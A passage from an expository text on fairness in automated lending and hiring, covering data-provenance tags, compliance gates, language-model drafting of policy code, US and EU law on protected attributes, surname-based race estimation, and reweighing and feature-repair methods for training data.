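Shaikh and colleagues also observed that a ban on using gender is much easier to check than a rule against gender bias. The postcode rule is the easier kind, but enforcing it still takes some work.

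### The postcode rule in a small pipeline

Suppose the lender builds a model to set interest rates. An engineer starts with a table of applications that includes each person's postcode, income and loan amount. She looks up the typical house price for each postcode in a purchased table, divides the loan amount by that price, and deletes the postcode column. She then trains the model on income and this ratio. A check that searches the model's inputs for a column called "postcode" finds nothing, although the interest rate still depends on where people live.

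To catch this, the lender can tag each column with its permitted purposes and have software work out the tags of any new column. A new column may serve only the purposes that all of its sources permit. If $P(c)$ is the set of permitted purposes of column $c$, and the new column comes from $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

$$P(\text{new}) = P(s_1) \cap P(s_2)$$

| Column | Sources | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
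| Income | Applicant | Credit decisions, pricing, fraud checks |
| Loan amount | Applicant | Credit decisions, pricing, fraud checks |
| Postcode | Applicant | Mailing, fraud checks |
| Area house price | Purchased table, postcode | Mailing, fraud checks |
| Loan amount ÷ area house price | Loan amount, area house price | Fraud checks |

The area house price comes from a purchased table that anyone may use for any purpose, but each applicant's postcode determines which price the code looks up. This dependence is easy to miss. The software's record of where data came from and what happened to it, called provenance, must therefore include as sources the columns that the code uses to look up or filter rows, as well as the columns whose values it copies.

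The software can check the job before the code runs. It reads the script or database query, works out which columns feed the model, and compares their tags with the job's declared purpose, which is pricing. The ratio's tag allows only fraud checks, so the software stops the job. The engineer removes the ratio and trains the model on income and loan amount.

A model should also inherit the tags of its training data, because it is computed from that data. The lender may train a fraud model on postcodes, but the fraud score then carries the same restriction as the postcodes, so the pricing model can't use it.

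Before release, a final check (a "gate") confirms that every input may be used for pricing, that the model passed the tests the compliance team chose, and that nobody has swapped the training data since the earlier check. To check the training data, the gate uses a hash, a short string that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does. If any check fails, the gate blocks the release.

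Each step also adds a log entry recording the time, the person, the version of the rule and the result. Every entry includes a hash of the one before it, so if someone later edits entry 14, it no longer matches the hash in entry 15. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the lender should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor. Shaikh and colleagues proposed a blockchain, which has a similar effect because several parties hold copies.

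### Tracking data in real systems

Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs a system of this kind called Policy Zones. The company previously relied on access lists, which require a physically separate dataset for each purpose, and on checks scattered through its code, which engineers had to keep auditing as the code changed (Meta, 2024). In Policy Zones, engineers label the source data, and the software requires everything derived from it to carry restrictions at least as strict. A new rule starts in a logging mode that only reports violations. Before switching on enforcement, engineers resolve each violation by labelling the destination, blocking the flow, or recording that no restricted data passes through.

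According to Meta (2025), the system analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, mostly by parsing database queries, and its labels also cover model training and the models themselves. Meta gives no figures for how many forbidden uses the system misses or how many legitimate ones it blocks.

It does describe several difficulties, including "label creep", in which restrictions spread to data that doesn't need them. If the lender tagged whole tables instead of columns, for example, joining the postcode table to the income table would make income unusable for pricing. Meta lets engineers remove a label under controlled conditions, such as an expert review. The software also can't always determine which inputs affect which outputs in code written in general-purpose programming languages, and Meta still keeps some of that processing physically separate. A single complex requirement may involve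 hundreds or thousands of engineers.

Research tools do similar tracking for ordinary data-science code, mainly to find mistakes. Grafberger (2024), *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, describes mlinspect, a library that extracts a graph of operations from a Python script and follows individual rows through it. The library can report how each step changes a group's share of the data. Suppose the lender drops applicants with missing incomes, which lowers group B's share from 33.3% to 30.9%, and then drops those with short credit histories, which lowers it to 28.0%. The library would show both declines even though nothing in the script refers to group B.

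Grafberger acknowledges that mlinspect examines one operation at a time. Neither step would trigger an alarm set at three percentage points, although together they remove more than five. The tool also needs code written with standard operations it can recognise. Vamsa, another tool, reads scripts without running them. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) cites coverage of 74% to 97% in Vamsa's experiments. That would be good for debugging but leaves gaps in a system meant to enforce a ban.

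*FairPrep* (2019) is a framework for experiments that brought data cleaning into studies of fairness methods. The paper showed that cleaning and sound evaluation practice can change how well those methods appear to work. The framework helps a team choose a pipeline, but it does not enforce data or use policies.

### Gates and the toolkits behind them

A gate needs rules that software can evaluate. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) adapted a US government format for cybersecurity controls to write such rules. Each rule specifies a metric, a threshold, the stage at which to check it, and whether a failure should be logged silently, produce a warning or stop the pipeline. They tested the system on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. The ratio of favourable outcomes between age groups was 0.286, below the threshold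 of 0.50, so training would have stopped in blocking mode. The software also recorded hashes of the data and the program libraries in use.

The same test shows how much a gate depends on the people who set it up. The threshold for age was 0.50 and the one for gender was 0.80. The format has a field for justifying a threshold, but the software can't judge the justification. The results table gives the gender ratio as 0.818, which passes, while the text gives 0.787, which would fail. (Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.)

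The metrics in such gates often come from free fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that used any of 13 such toolkits. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 actually used one. About 71% of these were for learning or exploration, and the other 60 addressed real-world tasks such as credit approval or predicting which patients would stay in care.

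Developers applied the toolkits after data labelling in 66% of the projects, after feature extraction in 63%, and after model evaluation in 43%. Many projects used them at several stages. The figures are approximate because Das and colleagues identified the stages by searching for keywords. One of their examples of use at the data stage calls a helper function unrelated to fairness.

Of the 60 real-world projects, only about 17% directly used a metric that compares groups. Most used basic quantities, such as the number of false positives, that a developer can use to build a comparison. None used the toolkits' metrics for individuals or for subgroups such as older women. In the toolkits' discussion forums, users often struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation and asked which method to apply. The study can't show how common the toolkits are overall, because it has no count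 of comparable machine-learning projects and had no access to the private code of banks or employers. But it suggests that, at least in public code, people mostly use the toolkits to learn about fairness.

### Rules written by language models

Software can enforce a written policy only once it is translated into code, and language models can now draft that translation. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) converts written rules about who may access which data into Rego, a programming language for policies. It produced code that compiled for 371 of 389 rules. Of those, 98.9% passed tests with requests they should refuse, but a rule that refused every request would also pass, so this figure alone doesn't show that the code is correct. Only 82.2% passed tests with requests they should allow, and the paper attributes most of these failures to faulty tests.

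Model-written access policies are less accurate when decisions depend on more conditions. *Reparo* (2026) compared the decisions of such policies with independently generated answers. The two agreed in 98.2% to 99.6% of cases for OpenFGA, a policy language whose decisions depend on few conditions, and in 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego, whose decisions depend on more.

A missing condition can be serious. For example, "Patients may read their own records" might become code that compiles without errors but lets patients read any record. The system in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) therefore looks for phrases such as "their own" in the original sentence. If the code has no matching condition, the system sends it back to the language model for correction.

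Regulations are harder to turn into code than access rules. *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on rules from the Beijing Stock Exchange. Working from the raw text, a small model wrote correct code on the first attempt about 53% of the time, but 70% of the tasks only required filling in one or two missing lines. It almost never succeeded when it had to write the whole program. Its overall success rate rose to 78% when people first broke the rule into parts and wrote out the reasoning, but this is much of the work that automation was supposed to save.

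In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn statutes into code with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a smaller model then answered about written case descriptions. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 90.7 out of 100 on the AI Act, 61.2 on the EU's general data protection law and 55.3 on South Korea's privacy law, which has the most cross-references for its length. A language model also checks the code, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't establish whether the code preserves the statute's meaning.

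Today's best models would probably make fewer coding errors than the models in these two tests. They would still have to choose how to read an ambiguous rule, and Li and colleagues excluded the most ambiguous rules from their data. For now, it makes sense to have a model draft the rule, a person approve it, and ordinary code enforce it the same way every time.

Many current tools give advice but don't enforce policies. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes one that comes close to the 2017 proposal. A language model compares the declared purpose of a data request with policies written in plain language and warns the data's owner, who then decides on the request.

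### What software cannot settle

Provenance tracks calculations, so it misses correlations. Suppose the lender's application form asks for the applicant's nearest branch and broadband provider. Neither answer is derived from the postcode, so both would pass the tag check, but together they may reveal the district. Changing an applicant's postcode to see whether the interest rate changes would not detect this, because the model doesn't use the postcode as an input. Shaikh and colleagues were aware of such indirect influence and pointed to a testing tool that accounts for correlations between inputs.

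The lender could also train a second model to predict the district from the pricing inputs. If there are ten equally large districts and the model is right 60% of the time, rather than the 10% expected by chance, the inputs still contain a lot of information about location. But income alone will predict the district to some extent. The lender has to decide whether its rule bans the postcode column or the influence of location and, if it bans influence, how much is too much.

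Purposes can be just as unclear. Under the rule "health data only for care", it is unclear whether a hospital may use the data to predict which patients will miss appointments. Software can compare a declared purpose with a list, but a person must decide whether scheduling belongs on the list, and an engineer must declare the purpose honestly.

Words such as "necessary" and "appropriate" have no number to compile. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, deal with this by making the provider declare one. For the AI Act's "appropriate" level of robustness, their threshold is

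$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level the provider claims in its documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum from a published benchmark or standard. A provider that claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 points and has a floor of 90% must reach 92%. The software records all three numbers so that an assessor can dispute them. This makes the choice visible, though a provider can still lower its threshold to the floor by claiming less.

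Paul and Nandy wrote 43 such checks and tried them on two commercial systems. The checks reproduced all 12 problems that a manual audit had found. For one of the systems, a financial-advice chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. Two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy warn that a pass certifies only the encoded criteria.

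A log has the same limitation. The lender's log could prove that its pricing model never used postcodes, that the right people approved the model and that nobody altered the files, but Group B might still pay higher interest rates without justification. The log also omits work done outside the systems it covers, such as work in a spreadsheet that an analyst exported to a laptop.

Finally, rules can conflict. Restrictions are easy to combine because a system can enforce all of them at once. Meta had trouble with conflicting labels when it used one label for several requirements, and solved this by giving each requirement its own label. Separate labels don't resolve the conflict when one rule requires what another forbids. An employer might have to keep its hiring data for four years even though it promised applicants that it would delete their data on request. A lender might need to know its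 applicants' race to test for discrimination while another rule bars it from asking. Software can flag such a conflict if someone has encoded both rules, but which rule prevails is a legal question.

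## Whether a pipeline may collect and use race, sex and other protected attributes

To compute an impact ratio by race for its unsecured loans, a lender needs to know its applicants' race, but Regulation B, a US credit rule, generally forbids it to ask. European data protection law creates a similar problem for ethnicity, religion and health.

How serious the conflict is depends on how the lender uses the attribute. Using it to measure outcomes, by comparing approval rates for groups A and B after the decisions, carries the least legal risk. Using it to make decisions, for example by setting a lower cut-off for group B, carries the most. Lawyers disagree mainly about two other uses. The lender could correct its data, for instance by giving more weight to records from group B, or it could train a model with the attribute but leave it out of the inputs, so that the finished model never receives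 an applicant's group.

### What a US lender may ask

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a loan. One exception is a self-test, which a creditor runs to check its own compliance with ECOA. The creditor must then tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it wants the information to monitor compliance, and that it may not discriminate on the basis of an answer or a refusal. If it plans to infer missing answers from applicants' appearance or surnames, it must disclose that too. Because answering is voluntary, applicants who answer may differ from those who don't.

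For mortgages, by contrast, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age from people who want to buy or refinance their main home. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender must record ethnicity, race and sex from appearance or surname as far as it can. So the lender can compute its impact ratio directly for mortgages but usually has to estimate it for unsecured loans, even when the same people apply for both.

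Even when a lender has the data, Regulation B, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), bars it from considering these attributes "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires doing so. A lower cut-off for group B would plainly break that rule. It is less clear whether a lender "considers" race when it uses race to train a model but not to score applicants. Using self-test answers for such training would be awkward, since the lender told applicants that it was collecting the answers to monitor compliance.

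Special purpose credit programmes used to let creditors lawfully consider race in their decisions, but the CFPB's 2026 rule bars for-profit creditors from doing so, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Federal regulators then issued guidance in August forbidding some of these programmes. Some banks had already closed theirs, according to Place (2026) in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*.

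### The European exception for detecting bias

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a European lender can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The lender could ask for explicit consent to process data on ethnicity, but consent must be freely given, and someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse.

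Another exception in Article 9 lets EU or national law authorise processing for a substantial public interest. The AI Act of 2024 relied on this exception in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats that provision as part of a wider conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

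The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The organisation must still comply with the GDPR, and it must meet six conditions:

- It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
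- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality see the data.
- It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

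Article 4a also covers more organisations than the old exception, which applied only to providers of high-risk systems. It extends to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A bank that buys its credit model can therefore test it on its own applicants. Article 4a permits these additional organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep such processing "strictly necessary". The adopted text uses that phrase for both the providers of high-risk systems and the additional organisations.

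The regulation entered into force in late July 2026. According to its preamble, providers should be able to rely on Article 4a while they prepare for the high-risk duties that start in December 2027.

Article 4a's ban on access by other parties seems to prevent an outside auditor from examining the records, although the lender could run the auditor's code itself and return only totals. The deletion rule suits a single repair better than quarterly monitoring, which needs new data after each correction. Estimating ethnicity instead of asking for it probably doesn't avoid the conditions, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can count as special-category data. Article 4a also does not permit a lender to decide loans by ethnicity, which the equality directives treat as direct discrimination.

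A second omnibus would amend the GDPR itself. Its exception for residual special-category data in AI training sets would mainly help developers who can't remove every trace of such data, and would do little for a lender that wants to collect ethnicity data deliberately. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU institutions had not begun final negotiations on the proposal as of October 2026.

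### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US lenders and regulators often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method combines census tables of surnames with census data on where people live. For each group, the analyst multiplies two numbers: $n$, the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and $a$, the share of the whole national group that lives in the applicant's area. With two groups, the probability of belonging to B is B's product divided by the sum of both:

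$$\text{probability of B} = \frac{n_B\,a_B}{n_A\,a_A + n_B\,a_B}$$

With more groups, the denominator has one product per group. Suppose an applicant has the surname Marlow. Her country has 200 million people in group A and 40 million in group B, and her neighbourhood has 2,000 residents from A and 2,400 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Marlow | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the national group living in the neighbourhood | 0.001% | 0.006% |
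| Product, in units of 0.001% | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| BISG probability | 28% | 72% |

If nothing else is known about a person, the chance that she belongs to group B is about 17%. Her surname alone raises it to 30%, and her neighbourhood alone raises it to 55%. Together they raise it to 72%, because each is separate evidence for group B.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race by treating surname and address as separate evidence, which is valid only if the two are unrelated among people of the same race. Families often break this assumption because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). On Florida voter records, BISG assigned 15.1% of people to the wrong group and missed 99% of those in the "Other" category, according to figures cited in *STRATA* (2025).

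In 2013, the CFPB used BISG to support a $98 million action against the car lender Ally. Critics objected that the method exaggerated the disparities.

### How the errors change the measured gap

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when that objection is right. The usual approach assigns an applicant to a group if the probability that they belong to it exceeds a cut-off, and drops everyone else. Marlow counts as a member of B if the cut-off is 50%, but drops out of the analysis if it is 80%. Their alternative uses the probabilities as weights, so she counts as 0.72 of a person in B and 0.28 in A.

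In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The analyst knows only where people live, so the single-label method assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poorer one to B.

| Approval policy | True gap (points) | Single label | Weighted |
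|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer neighbourhood, nobody in the poorer | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Richer: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The first two policies are examples from Chen and colleagues, and the third swaps the groups' approval rates in the second. The single-label method exaggerates the gap in all three because it treats a difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between races. The weighted method is exactly right when race makes no difference within a neighbourhood. Otherwise the error in group $u$'s approval rate is

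$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A=u],\,Y \mid Z)\right]}{P(A=u)}$$

where $A$ is the person's true group, $Y$ is approval and $Z$ is whatever the analyst uses to guess the group. In the third policy, group A does better than group B among people with the same address, and the weighted method misses more than a quarter of the gap. Unfortunately, that is the pattern a regulator looking for discrimination would most want to detect. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that the single-label method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off, while the weighted method tended to understate it.

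Assigning each person a single group label can also understate a gap. A proxy might label 90% of the lender's 3,000 applicants correctly but mistake 200 people in A for members of B and 100 people in B for members of A. If these mistakes are unrelated to approval, the apparent approval rates are 55.3% for A and 40.9% for B, so the gap shrinks from 18.75 points to 14.4 and the impact ratio rises from 0.667 to 0.74. Xin and colleagues show that the same mixing affects regression analyses, even when the proxy is accurate overall. In North Carolina voter records linked to car-insurance prices, they found that proxy errors also varied with an area's make-up and wealth, which could shrink or inflate the result.

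Two studies of mortgage data found that disparities were overstated, but a 2024 study of small-business loans that checked race against images found that they were understated. *STRATA* reports a bias of up to 43% in that study. A lender can't assume that any error in its estimate will overstate the disparity.

Researchers have proposed several corrections, each with its own assumption. One, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded factors. This fails if, for example, recent immigrants in group B have both distinctive surnames and lower approval rates. *ℓBISG* (2026), a variant that uses separate name lists for each group, includes a formula for the bias that appears when surname and outcome are related within a race. In health care, where patients' race is often recorded late, *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025)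 found that guessing it from names and addresses did not fully make up for the delay.

The most cautious approach, which Kallus and co-workers developed in 2022, is to report every gap compatible with the data. For the third policy, an analyst who sees approvals only by neighbourhood, 77 in the richer and 23 in the poorer, can conclude that group A received between 47 and 93 of the 100 approvals. The gap could be anywhere from 6 points in B's favour to 86 in A's. More informative proxies narrow the range, but it may still be too wide to show whether a legal threshold such as 0.8 is met.

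### Leaving the attribute out of the model

If the lender does know each applicant's group, leaving it out of the model's inputs may change very little. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) point out in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if other variables identify the group exactly, a model can reproduce any rule that uses the group, even without receiving the group as an input.

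Leaving out a protected attribute can also hurt every group. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a case in which a variable means different things in different groups. For instance, 80% of people who recently changed jobs might repay in one group and 30% in the other, with the percentages reversed for those who stayed. If the groups are equally large and the lender requires a 60% chance of repayment, it could approve half the applicants by using group membership. Without it, every applicant appears to have a 55% chance of repaying, so the lender approves nobody. Real variables rarely reverse this completely, but weaker versions of the problem are plausible.

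A model trained with a protected attribute but denied it at decision time can use other traits as proxies. Lipton and colleagues showed this with simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women, and women generally had longer hair. The model was trained to equalise hiring rates between the sexes without using sex as an input at decision time, and it did so by favouring applicants with long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost offers because their hair was short, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

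They then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, half of them for testing. Admission rates for men and women were nearly equal, so they simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The constraint changed 43 decisions in the test data from admit to reject, including five for women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a rule favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This would disadvantage women who choose a mostly male field.

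Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for given selection rates in each group, separate cut-offs are at least as accurate as any rule that hides the attribute. The proof assumes that the builder knows each person's true chance of success. In the admissions test, separate cut-offs gave an impact ratio of 0.783, compared with 0.776 for the hidden-attribute method at the same accuracy. The hidden-attribute method could go no higher, whereas separate cut-offs reached nearly 1 with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The experiments used one constraint algorithm from 2017, so the figures are weak evidence about newer ones. The unfairness within groups is a more general problem, because a model without access to the attribute has to rely on features that correlate with it.

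### *Ricci* and the dispute over race-aware design

The more accurate remedy is harder to use under US law. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Regulation B's ban on considering these attributes has much the same effect for credit. The open question is whether builders may consider race when designing a model that applies one rule to everyone.

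Both sides rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven lost because it discarded the results of a promotion exam without a strong basis in evidence. The Supreme Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim built on that distinction in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). On her reading, the city took an opportunity away from identifiable people who had prepared for a known exam, whereas an employer that finds bias in a model and revises it for future applicants does not. In later work, Kim argued that many race-aware steps, such as collecting better data on a group the model misjudges, are not disparate treatment and so need no special justification.

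Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), defends some uses of race inside a model. She distinguishes treating race as a reason for a decision from using it to determine which other facts are informative. If frequent house moves predicted default in group A but not in group B, a model might need an applicant's group as an input so that it counted moves only for group A. Her argument could therefore extend to using race when deciding on an application, but Regulation B's wording is a serious obstacle to that use.

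The Office of Legal Counsel takes nearly the opposite view in its 2026 opinion. It objects to any step meant to alter the racial balance, which leaves little room to distinguish designing a test from discarding its results. It stresses that *Ricci* left open whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution. But the Office does not address the Court's remark about test design or discuss algorithms.

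That remark makes Kim's argument about *Ricci* itself the stronger one, though the Office can point to later decisions hostile to racial preferences, including the 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions. The Office's constitutional argument also depends on government pressure, because the Constitution's equality guarantee binds the state and not private lenders. Regulation B no longer contains the effects test, which reduces federal pressure on unsecured lending, so a challenge to a lender's voluntary changes would have to rest mainly on ECOA's ban on disparate treatment.

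The outcome of a case could then depend on why the lender changed its model. Suppose the lender finds that the model underestimates how many applicants in group B would repay. Correcting that error makes the predictions more accurate, though it also alters the racial balance of approvals. If the lender instead penalises the model during training until the impact ratio reaches 0.80, it is aiming for a particular racial balance, and the Office's objection applies fully.

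## Correcting the training data

Training data can leave people out, measure them badly, or give their cases misleading labels. A label is the outcome attached to each past case, which the model learns to predict. Each fault needs a different repair, and a change that doesn't address the fault may only alter the racial balance of the data without correcting the error.

| Fault | How it might arise at the lender | Repair that fits |
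|---|---|---|
| Missing people | The lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused | Collect the missing outcomes, for example by approving a small random sample of such applicants |
| Mismeasured input | The application form misses irregular income, which is more common in group B | Measure income another way, such as from bank statements |
| Wrong label | "Ever missed a payment" stands in for "failed to repay the loan" | Change the label |
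| Biased label | The label is approval by past loan officers, who turned down good applicants in group B | Predict repayment instead or, failing that, reweigh or relabel the records |
| No fault | Group B really does have more debt | None, because narrowing the gap is a policy choice and not a correction |

Giving existing records more weight compensates poorly for people missing from the data. If group B makes up a third of applicants but a tenth of the records, weights can restore its share. But if those records include no self-employed people from group B, the weighted data won't include any either.

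### When the label stands for the wrong thing

The best-known case of a wrong label comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to pick patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one such score with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

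The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the spending gap, including practical barriers to getting care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them.

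Checking the score against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have revealed almost none of the bias. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The researchers could detect the bias only because they had a separate measure of health.

They then trained three models in the same way and changed only the label. For each model, they looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk:

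| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Using the health label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The model trained on it was worse at identifying expensive patients but better at identifying sick ones, which is preferable if the programme is meant to help sick people.

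The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it tried a label that combined health and cost and kept everything else the same, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (The paper's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, is from a simulation. It replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally healthy at the margin.)

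Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though chance could easily explain a difference that small. If the patients with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked instead, 26.9% would have been Black.

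The new label probably has a milder version of the old label's fault, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

### Reweighing past decisions

Sometimes no better label is available. Suppose the lender has only its loan officers' past decisions to learn from, and suspects that they undervalued applicants in group B. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed giving each record a weight that depends on its group and label:

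$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group, label})}$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. If the officers made the 1,500 approvals and 1,500 refusals in the lender's table, half of the labels are approvals. A third of the applicants are in group B, so approved applicants from group B would make up 1/3 × 1/2 = 16.7% of the records if group and label were unrelated. They actually make up 12.5%, so each of these records gets a weight of 16.7 / 12.5 = 1.33.

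| Record | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 1,125 | 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Group A, refused | 875 | 1.14 | 1,000 |
| Group B, approved | 375 | 1.33 | 500 |
| Group B, refused | 625 | 0.80 | 500 |

After weighting, both groups have a 50% approval rate and keep their original sizes. During training, a mistake on an approved applicant from group B counts 1.33 times as much as before. The lender needs to know each person's group to compute the weights, but not to score new applicants.

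For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the four categories reach the proportions that weighting would give. They also tested a more intrusive method called massaging, which changes the labels. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in approval rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of applicants, here 0.1875 × 2,000 × 1,000 / 3,000 = 125. A preliminary model ranks the applicants. The lender then relabels the 125 highest-ranked refusals in group B as approvals and the 125 lowest-ranked approvals in group A as refusals. Calegari and colleagues caution that the law may not always permit such edits, so a builder should make as few as possible.

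Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on US census records by predicting who earned more than $50,000. A decision tree's rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points, but on Dutch census data the same deletion cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9. Duplicating and dropping the most borderline records reduced the US gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing also kept accuracy high but generally had a worse trade-off than massaging.

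They measured accuracy against the original labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, a model that stops discriminating will disagree with them more often, so part of the measured drop in accuracy may not be a real loss.

Equalising the training data by reweighing does not guarantee equal predictions. In the lender's debt table, the officers approved 70% of applicants with low debt and 20% of those with high debt in both groups. Suppose a model receives only the debt level and approves everyone at a level where past approvals outnumber refusals. Reweighing changes the two percentages to 67.9% and 22.8%, so the model still approves everyone with low debt and nobody with high debt. It therefore approves 72.5% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.48, which is worse than the officers' 0.67. Because the officers had treated the two groups alike at each debt level, reweighing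 had no bias to correct.

### Repairing the inputs

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman et al., 2014) introduced feature repair, which changes the inputs and leaves the labels alone. It takes a numeric column such as income, ranks people within their own group, and gives everyone at the same rank the same new value. For example, if the median income is $40,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B, a lender could set both to $35,000. The order within each group stays the same, so income still helps to predict repayment. The repair requires no model training. If a full repair reduces accuracy too much, the lender can move values only part of the way.

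After a full repair, nobody can infer a person's group from the income column alone, but several repaired columns together may still reveal it. If high earners tend to have large debts in group A and small debts in group B, income and debt together can indicate a person's group even though each column has the same distribution in both groups. The method also works better for numbers than for categories such as occupation, which have no natural order.

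A bigger problem is that a lender must know a new applicant's group to repair her data. Two applicants from different groups who both earn $40,000 would get different repaired incomes, because $40,000 is the median in group A but well above the median in group B. This is close to having separate cut-offs for each group, and it raises the same legal difficulty under Regulation B.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaced the whole record instead of repairing it column by column. Their method learns a small set of prototypes, which are artificial typical applicants, and describes each real applicant by how close she is to each one. If $d(x, v_k)$ is the distance between applicant $x$ and prototype $v_k$, her probability of assignment to that prototype is

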